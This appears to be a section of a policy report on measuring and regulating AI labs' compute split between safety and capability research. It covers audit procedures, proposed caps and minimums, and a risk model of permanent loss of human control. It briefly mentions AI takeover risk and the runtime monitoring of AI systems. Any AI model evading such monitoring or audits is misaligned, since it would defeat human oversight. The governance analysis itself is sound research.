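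Another reason to be careful about what counts as safety research is that, when a lab does far more capability research, mislabeling a small part of it can nearly double the measured safety share. Suppose a lab uses 940 research chips for capabilities and 60 for safety. If it mislabels 5 percent of its capability work as safety, 47 chips are miscounted and the safety share rises from 6 percent to 10.7 percent. If it mislabels 5 percent of its safety work as capability research, only three chips are miscounted and the share falls to 5.7 percent.

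Westover and Sheffield's definition is designed to limit capability research, so it deliberately produces a low safety share and isn't a neutral measure of safety research. They acknowledge that it doesn't perfectly track whether an activity will improve capabilities, and they think the boundary is too fuzzy for any definition to do so. They also treat activities that need little compute as negligible. That works for a limit on chips, but a theoretical result could matter a great deal for safety and add almost nothing to the total.

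Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, use a similar rule as part of a plan for audited disclosures. They count compute as capabilities compute if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Several common jobs are hard to place under rules like these:

- Customers' conversations. Answering a customer is not research, but the lab may later train a model on the exchange. Dean and Larsen would count the compute for such exchanges toward capabilities.
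- Coding agents. The same agent may fix a safety team's test in the morning and speed up a training program in the afternoon. Dean and Larsen would divide internal use of models according to the work it supports, so the lab has to record what each session was for.
- Tests of dangerous abilities. A test of hacking skill helps a lab decide whether a model is safe to release. If researchers then train the next model on similar tasks, the same test has helped to improve its capabilities.
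- Automated researchers. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and points out that such a system could also do safety research. Training it would clearly count as capability research. Running it on an alignment problem might count as safety, but only if the results don't also help to build stronger models.

The last case could become the most important, because it resembles the Superalignment team's original plan. A lab that spent heavily on an automated researcher to solve alignment would have to report all the training compute as capability research. A skeptic would say this is correct, since the lab could use the finished system for either purpose. The lab could reply that the rule hides its largest investment in safety. Compute logs couldn't settle the dispute, because both sides would accept the chip-hour figures but disagree about what the lab will do later.

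### One lab with several safety shares

Dean and Larsen illustrate their disclosures with an imaginary lab. It uses 64 percent of its compute for capability R&D, 4 percent for other R&D, 4 percent for safeguard classifiers and 21 percent for customers (including 2 percent for exchanges that it later trains on). The remaining 7 percent is idle. If all the other R&D is safety research, safety gets 5.9 percent of R&D compute, very close to Anthropic's figure.

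Dean and Larsen's 64 percent includes mixed-purpose work, but they don't say how much. Suppose it is 12 of the 64 points. The lab could then calculate its safety share in at least eight ways:

| What counts as safety | Share of R&D compute | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research with no capability benefit | 5.9% | 4% |
| The same, plus half of the mixed-purpose work | 14.7% | 10% |
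| The same, plus all of the mixed-purpose work | 23.5% | 16% |
| All of these, plus safeguard classifiers | 27.8% | 20% |

For the bottom row, the lab also adds the classifiers to its R&D total, which gives 20 ÷ 72. The highest result is about seven times the lowest, even though the lab uses its chips the same way in every row. The lab could therefore say that a fifth of its compute goes to safety, and a critic could put the share at a twenty-fifth, with both telling the truth.

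The choice of rule also determines which changes a reader can see. If the lab moves all 4 points of its safety research with no capability benefit into mixed-purpose projects, the strict share of R&D compute falls from 5.9 percent to zero, but the broad share, which includes mixed-purpose work, stays at 23.5 percent. If the lab instead moves half of its mixed-purpose compute, or 6 points, to pure capability research, the broad share falls to 14.7 percent and the strict share doesn't change. Outsiders could detect both kinds of change only if the lab published both shares, calculated the same way each time.

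## Proposals to fix the safety share by rule

A lab's leaders can reverse an increase in its safety share, and OpenAI's pledge showed how hard it is for outsiders to hold a company to such a promise. Since 2024, researchers have proposed several rules that would set a minimum for safety research, a maximum for capability research, or both. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, six AI and chip companies agreed to monitor their models and accept independent audits, but Gan points out that the accord sets no amount of compute for safety research.

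### A third of the research budget

According to Gan, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues argued in 2024 that safety and ethical use should receive at least a third of AI R&D budgets. A budget includes salaries and grants as well as chips, so a lab could meet part of this target without giving its safety researchers any more compute. The target also includes ethical use, so it covers much more than the research OpenAI described in 2023.

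Even if the rule applied only to compute, it would require a large change. Dean and Larsen's hypothetical lab uses 68 percent of its total compute for R&D, including 4 percent for research with no capability benefit. A third of its R&D compute would be about 23 percent of its total compute, almost six times that 4 percent. Anthropic's published share of about 6 percent of R&D compute would have to rise more than fivefold, though Anthropic left out mixed-purpose work, some of which might count toward the third.

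### Minimum shares for customers and safety

In August 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development. Pacing means delaying the date at which labs reach a given level of capability. A week later, the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, published *How to pace the US frontier*, which suggested rules that the United States could adopt by itself.

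One proposal would require each leading lab to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research. That would leave at most 5 percent for capability research, compared with 64 percent in Dean and Larsen's imaginary lab. Labs could also meet the safety minimum by donating compute to nonprofits that work on AI safety. They would have to publish the code and results of their own safety research, with limited exceptions.

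The group wanted strict limits to begin around the time AI can fully automate software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for this ranged from 2027 to 2030. They disagreed about whether strict limits would help as early as 2026, but all favored a moderate trial. They suggested a safety minimum of roughly 5 to 20 percent, partly to work out how much the labs should have to publish.

### Logging and auditing every job

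By November, the group was focusing on a cap on capability research and how auditors could check it. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that auditors need to confirm that a lab divides its known chips as it claims and that it has no others. He thinks nearly every way of slowing AI depends on both checks. For example, if a law barred labs from using their newest models for research, a lab could evade it by running those models on chips the auditors didn't know about.

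Lifland also explains why a limit should cover everyday experiments as well as large training runs. If a rule delays only large training runs, researchers keep finding better methods in the meantime, and the lab can apply them all at once when it gets permission to train. A competitor could steal the unused methods.

Dean and Larsen published a procedure a week after Lifland's article:

1. The lab logs every job that uses its chips. For a research job, the log records who ran it, when, on which chips, and with what code and data, along with any other jobs or AI agents it started. For a customer's request, it records the model, the amount of text and whether the lab will train on the exchange.
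2. The lab converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. AI systems and staff then sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. The lab also estimates how much compute was idle.
3. The lab publishes the split, perhaps every two weeks, with an explanation of its method and an estimate of the error. It also describes about 30 of the projects it classified as having no capability benefit, chosen at random in proportion to their compute.
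4. An outside auditor verifies the report.

The random sample in step 3 makes it risky to mislabel many projects. If a fraction *f* of the compute in this category really belongs to capability research, then

chance that the sample includes a mislabeled project = 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>30</sup>

If 10 percent of projects are mislabeled, the chance of sampling at least one of them is 96 percent. If 2 percent are, the chance is 45 percent for one report and 91 percent over four reports with independent samples. Readers would still have to recognize the project as capability research from the lab's own description.

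Dean and Larsen want labs to publish these figures where a false statement has legal consequences. They suggest starting with the safety frameworks that a California law, SB 53, requires, then moving to financial disclosures or a regulation with stronger penalties. They expect this to improve internal checks too, since a lab's chief executive and board would want to be sure they weren't signing something false.

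#### The cap and the estimated delay

Dean and Larsen give an example of how the imaginary lab could move compute away from capability research:

| Use of all compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Customer exchanges that the lab later trains on | 2% | 1% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| R&D with no capability benefit | 4% | 11% |
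| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Counting the exchanges used for training, compute for capabilities falls from 66 to 20 percent of the lab's total, and most of the difference goes to customers. Safety research gains only 7 percentage points, but its share of R&D compute rises from 6 to 37 percent because total R&D shrinks. The lab would then pass a test requiring a third of R&D compute to go to safety, though safety research would use only about a ninth of all its compute.

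They propose a stricter cap than the one in the example, 15 percent from January 2027. They estimate that it would delay an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves AI, by roughly a year. They say this would most likely not be enough to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable. They published the plan quickly because they considered the problem urgent, and they aren't very confident in any particular detail.

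#### How companies might cheat

A cap that slows a company down gives it a strong reason to cheat, and Dean and Larsen don't think the basic procedure could withstand that pressure. They are especially worried about two problems that can arise even if nobody sets out to lie:

- Outside compute. A lab could have another company produce training data, or use a competitor's model for its own research. The chips involved wouldn't appear in the lab's log.
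- Misclassification. Staff could describe capability research as something else, and would have more reason to do so as the cap got tighter.

Executives could also lie, or employees could conspire without their leaders' knowledge. A lab that expected a cap could generate a large stock of training data before the rule took effect. In August, the AI Futures Project suggested that labs agree not to buy data generated by outside AI or train on their customers' exchanges. It also suggested interviews and legal protection for whistleblowers. Dean and Larsen propose that labs state in their reports that they aren't using outside compute or misclassifying capability work.

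Dean and Larsen think that, with further safeguards, auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to mislead them. If that means 6 percent of all compute, the audits could easily detect a fall from 66 to 20 percent. They would be much less useful for checking a small safety share, because a lab that reported 4 percent might be doing no safety research. A lab that reported 15 percent for capabilities might be using 21 percent.

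### A quarter of compute at a set level of capability

Two days after Dean and Larsen's plan appeared, ptd (2026) proposed a rule on LessWrong that would take effect only when AI became more capable. Under *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, labs would commit to devoting a quarter of their compute to safety by the time models reached 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The share would rise further as models improved.

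The 25 percent comes from nuclear power, where by the post's figures safety often accounts for at least 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital cost. The trigger level is based on damage. The post puts the cost of the Chernobyl disaster at $700 billion and that of the most damaging AI attack so far, a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, at $3 billion to $6 billion. The strongest public model at the time of the hack scored 169. The writer assumes that danger doubles with every five points, so

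increase in danger from 169 to 205 = 2<sup>(205 − 169) ÷ 5</sup> = about 147 times

This would raise the damage from an attack to between $440 billion and $880 billion, a range that includes the figure for Chernobyl. But the doubling rule is weak because it measures danger by the length of tasks that AI could complete, which used to double with every five points. The writer admits that this is a heavy simplification.

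The writer also calls the proposal "obviously, not enough" because the AI Futures Project's forecasting model places AI that outperforms top experts at about 210 points, just above the trigger. The proposal's advantage is that labs might accept it, which could set a precedent for stricter rules.

### Gan's model of the trade-off

These proposals set percentages without working out in detail what customers or researchers would lose. Gan built a mathematical model to compare the costs. In it, a lab divides its compute into three shares that add up to one:

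capability research + safety research + customers = 1

The lab starts by giving 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. At those shares, the lab takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything, and its total compute doubles every six months.

#### Why halving research costs only four months

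The pace of capability research rises with the square root of its compute, so halving its share slows the work to 1 ÷ √2, or 71 percent, of its original pace at the same date and level of capability. Gan calculates the delay as follows:

1. Compute doubles every six months, so its square root, which Gan calls research capacity, doubles every 12. The capacity that a lab has accumulated by month *T* is proportional to 2<sup>*T* ÷ 12</sup> − 1.
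2. At full speed, the lab finishes in month 18, when this quantity is 2<sup>1.5</sup> − 1, or 1.83.
3. With half the share, the lab accumulates capacity at 71 percent of the rate. It finishes when the quantity reaches 1.83 × √2, or 2.59.
4. Solving 2<sup>*T* ÷ 12</sup> = 3.59 gives 22.1 months, a delay of 4.1 months.

Without any growth in compute, the delay would be 7.5 months. Growth shortens it because a slower lab does more of its work later, when it has more chips. The same method gives a delay of about nine months if a lab that would otherwise finish in 18 months cuts its capability share from 66 to 15 percent. That is fairly close to Dean and Larsen's estimate of a year, although Gan counts from a specific milestone and they count from January 2027.

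#### How safety research lowers the risk

The catastrophe in Gan's model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. The hazard is the chance of this happening in a given month if it hasn't happened yet:

hazard = (risk from running current models + risk from making them more capable) × e<sup>−*S*</sup>

Here *S* is the lab's accumulated safety knowledge. At the original 5 percent share, *S* grows fast enough to halve the hazard about every eight months. Slower capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability, but it also exposes people to the models at each level for longer.

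If *H* is the hazard added up over the whole period, then

probability of catastrophe = 1 − e<sup>−*H*</sup>

Gan sets this probability at 75 percent for a lab that keeps its original shares, then looks for better rules. Customers can lose services equal to 11.5 percent of what they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. The table shows the best rules Gan found that take all of the extra safety compute from customers and leave capability research at 50 percent:

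| Rule | Safety share | Customers' share | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original shares | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Constant increase | 14.8% | 35.2% | 58% |
| One change, 30 percent of the way to the final capability level | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52% |
| Up to 12 different shares | More than a third at first, falling to 5% halfway | The rest | 51% |

Devoting computing power to safety early works better because safety knowledge gained early reduces every later hazard. Customers also lose less, since the lab has fewer chips at that stage and its models are less useful. At this budget, rules that also cut capability research improved on the 51 percent by less than one percentage point.

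#### Whether customers or capability research should pay

A lab can take extra safety compute from customers or from capability research, and Gan compares how much risk each option removes per unit of service customers lose. Taking it from customers reduces their service but doesn't delay new capabilities. Taking it from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate, so the same chips reduce the hazard by about 25 percent more. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the chips that will be freed when the capability research ends.

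How much customers lose from that wait depends on how many of those chips they could use. In the baseline, taking compute from customers is the better option if they would get more than 63.5 percent of all compute after the research ends. If they could use all the freed chips immediately, their share would rise to 95 percent, so the compute for the extra safety research should come from them. If they could use none, perhaps because the lab built its data centers for training, their share would stay at 45 percent, and the compute should come from capability research as well.

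Where extra safety compute should come from can depend on how the lab already divides its compute. If capability research starts with more than about 64 percent, the extra should come from there, however many chips customers can use later, because a small cut would cause little delay. At least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, so Gan concludes that Anthropic should take extra safety compute from capability research. But the 73 percent includes free users and the staff's own use of Claude, so the true research share could be below 64 percent.

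The result also depends on how quickly additional service loses its value to customers. Different assumptions about this lower the 63.5 percent threshold to 43 percent or raise it to 240 percent. Any threshold above 95 percent means that capability research should always pay.

#### Assumptions behind the 75 and 51 percent

Neither probability is a forecast. Gan took the 75 percent and the 18 months from the AI Futures Project's August proposal, which gave them "for the sake of example" and described the project as highly uncertain about both the speed of AI progress and the difficulty of alignment. Gan also used the project's judgment that careful regulation could reduce the risk to about 40 percent. To match that figure, Gan assumed that safety research is productive enough for a 12-month pause at the start to reduce the risk to the same level. Much of the benefit of safety research in the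 model therefore comes from this assumption.

The best customer-funded rule reduces an original risk of 25 percent to 14 percent, and one of 5 percent to 2.6 percent. The 63.5 percent threshold stays the same when the original risk is 25 percent, so the choice between customers and capability research depends less on the assumed danger than the probabilities do.

The baseline also assumes that the danger ends once the lab has built AI that outperforms top experts. In one version where the danger continues, a fixed rule with the same limit on lost services leaves the probability of catastrophe at 99 percent. The model is more useful for comparing ways to divide compute than for predicting how much any of them would reduce the risk.

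### Objection: labs will relabel capability research

A safety minimum gives a lab a reason to call ordinary model improvement safety research. Westover and Sheffield propose counting doubtful work as capability research. The August proposal would instead require labs to publish their safety research. A lab that used its safety compute to improve its models would pay for the whole experiment and then have to share the results with its competitors. Auditors could therefore mostly check that the lab had published the work and wouldn't need to judge its purpose.

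Publication would also make some safety research less useful. A lab might keep its best methods out of experiments it had to publish, so its safety researchers would study models unlike the ones it sells. AI Futures Project suggests starting with a minimum of about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm even if all of it effectively went to capabilities. Auditors would let researchers withhold some details, such as code that reveals a model's design. Regulators could raise the minimum to 25 percent once the system seemed to produce safety results without much capability progress.

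Even genuine safety research can make models more capable. The group assumes in its projections that the 25 percent of compute for safety would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent for capability research. Since the rule leaves only 5 percent for that research, this would double the effective amount and, by Gan's square-root rule, speed up progress by about 41 percent. Publishing the safety research would also give any useful discoveries to labs that the rule didn't cover.

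Gan tested how much this kind of overlap matters to a regulator who must choose fixed shares before knowing how safety research will work. When safety research didn't advance capabilities, the chosen shares came within 0.15 percentage points of the best informed choice among the constant shares tested. When it did, the probability of catastrophe could be 5.9 points higher than necessary if customers could use all the freed chips. Mixed-purpose work slows a lab less than the regulator expects, so the regulator could have required more safety research without slowing the lab more than expected.

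### Objection: safety teams can't use that many chips

Safety knowledge doesn't grow in proportion to compute. In Gan's model, doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth. A lab that had to meet a quota quickly might run unneeded experiments just to use the compute.

Some safety work can use large amounts of compute. The August proposal mentions experiments and monitoring AI systems while they run, and Constantin reported that OpenAI's monitoring added about 20 percent to the compute used by the work it covered. But if monitoring counts toward a safety minimum, a lab might meet the requirement without doing any more research. Dean and Larsen avoid this by putting classifiers that check for misuse in a separate category.

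Donations to nonprofits could help if a lab's own teams ran out of useful experiments, since many outside researchers can't afford large ones. A cap on capability research avoids this problem because the lab can use the freed chips to serve customers.

The objection applies most strongly to Gan's best rules, which immediately raise the safety share from 5 percent to more than a third. The Superalignment team, for example, began without any methods ready to run at scale. If safety teams need a year of small experiments before they know what to do with a large cluster, they would waste part of an early increase. A gradual increase would suit them better, but the model predicts a smaller benefit from it.

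### Objection: competitors won't join

A company that limits its own capability research may lose customers and staff to one that doesn't. A federal law would mostly solve this within the United States, since it would apply the same percentages to every leading lab. Without a law, verified disclosures would at least let a company prove to its competitors that it was slowing down, which Dean and Larsen hope would encourage them to follow.

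China is harder to deal with. AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and methods. The group argues that the United States could slow down for a while and speed up again if China got close. China might also choose to slow down. But these replies support only a temporary slowdown, since the group estimates that the United States could wait at most about a year without an international agreement.

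In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research organization Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States' advantage in computing power matters more than a lead of a few months. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. In the table, China has 100 units of compute and the United States has 900. The table assumes that China continues to give capability research 66 percent of its compute, the same share as Dean and Larsen's imaginary lab.

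| US rule | US compute for capabilities | China's compute for capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| No limit, at 66 percent | 594 | 66 |
| 15 percent cap | 135 | 66 |
| August minimums, leaving 5 percent | 45 | 66 |

The United States would keep a two-to-one advantage under the cap but fall behind under the August minimums. The calculation favors the United States because it counts all of the country's AI compute, much of which doesn't belong to leading labs. Parrack also considers a case in which China could pool its compute but American companies could not. If four American companies divided the 135 units equally, each would have about 34, roughly half as much as a single Chinese project. A 15 percent cap therefore seems to leave the country as a whole ahead, but it might not do the same for any one American lab.

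Gan's model can't settle this question. It limits each delay to 12 months to represent a rival who might catch up, but the rival never reacts to what the regulated lab does.

### Objection: quotas reward spending, not results

A lab can meet a compute quota with poor safety research. The AI Futures Project accepts much of this criticism and also argues that a constant percentage slows AI at the wrong time. Most of the delay would come while models are still relatively weak, but extra time would be more useful later, when the risk is higher and AI systems can help with safety research.

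The group would ideally limit risk directly. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the danger from each company's plans, and the government might require an average existential risk of no more than about 1 percent a month. The group admits that this is enormous by the standards of other industries. US aviation rules, for example, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

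A risk limit would reward a lab for using a safer method or withdrawing a dangerous model, neither of which would help it meet a compute quota. But a risk limit depends on judgments that companies would try to influence and that a hostile government could use to punish a particular company. It might also encourage labs to reduce immediate dangers while neglecting long-term alignment research. A quota can protect research whose results are years away, and auditors can check it by counting chip-hours.

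The think tank IFP proposes leaving resources alone until automated AI research crosses a threshold for severe risk, then encouraging labs to shift compute and staff away from the dangerous work. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, would rather restrict labs' internal use of new models than reallocate compute. One version of this restriction would let researchers use only models at least several months old.

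Lifland and Dean, writing under their forum names elifland and romeo (2026), replied to Hubinger in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*. They rated caps as about as good as a delay on new models, or slightly better, and said that combining the two would be best if politics allowed it. A cap would slow research immediately, while a delay would have more effect over the long term. They were defending their own group's proposal, but said they might well change their minds.

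### How these rules would have changed the 2023 pledge

In the earlier illustration, where OpenAI's use of compute tripled every year, the pledge came to 80 of the 4,000 units the company used over four years. The table applies the later proposals to the same illustration, assuming that R&D takes 68 percent of all compute.

| Rule | Share for safety | Safety compute over four years | Most that capability research could get |
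|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pledge | 20% of compute secured by July 2023 | 80 units | No set limit |
| One-third call | A third of the R&D budget, applied to compute | About 910 units | Two thirds of R&D compute |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | 25% of all compute | 1,000 units | 5% of all compute |
| Dean and Larsen | No minimum | No guaranteed amount | 15% of all compute |
| ptd | 25%, read here as a share of all compute | 1,000 units if the trigger had already been reached | 75% of all compute |

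All the proposals that set a safety share account for a lab's growth, because the required amount rises with its compute or budget. The reports Dean and Larsen proposed would have fixed the unit of measurement and shown every two weeks how OpenAI was dividing its chips, so outsiders could have noticed a shortage in 2023 without relying on anonymous sources. But a lab could obey their 15 percent cap while keeping safety research at 4 percent and using the rest to serve customers.

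None of these rules reserves compute for aligning superintelligence, so OpenAI could have followed any of them and still shifted its effort from that problem to other kinds of safety research. The project descriptions in Dean and Larsen's reports, or the published results that the August proposal requires, would at least have made the change visible.

A safety minimum also doesn't guarantee chips to any particular team. But it would have changed the negotiations over flex compute, because an executive who turned down a Superalignment request while OpenAI was below the minimum would have had to find another safety project to use the chips.

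The proposals also differ in how they would be enforced. The August minimums depend on the federal government imposing them, which would take the decision away from the executives who controlled the chips in 2023. Anthropic's plan to have outside evaluators monitor its compute figures could provide some of the checking that the pledge lacked, but the company would still choose its own share. The forum proposal relies on labs making commitments, perhaps under government pressure. A lab that promised 25 percent at 205 points would not have to set aside that share until a model reached that score, and without a law its leaders could then decide that they needed the chips for something else.
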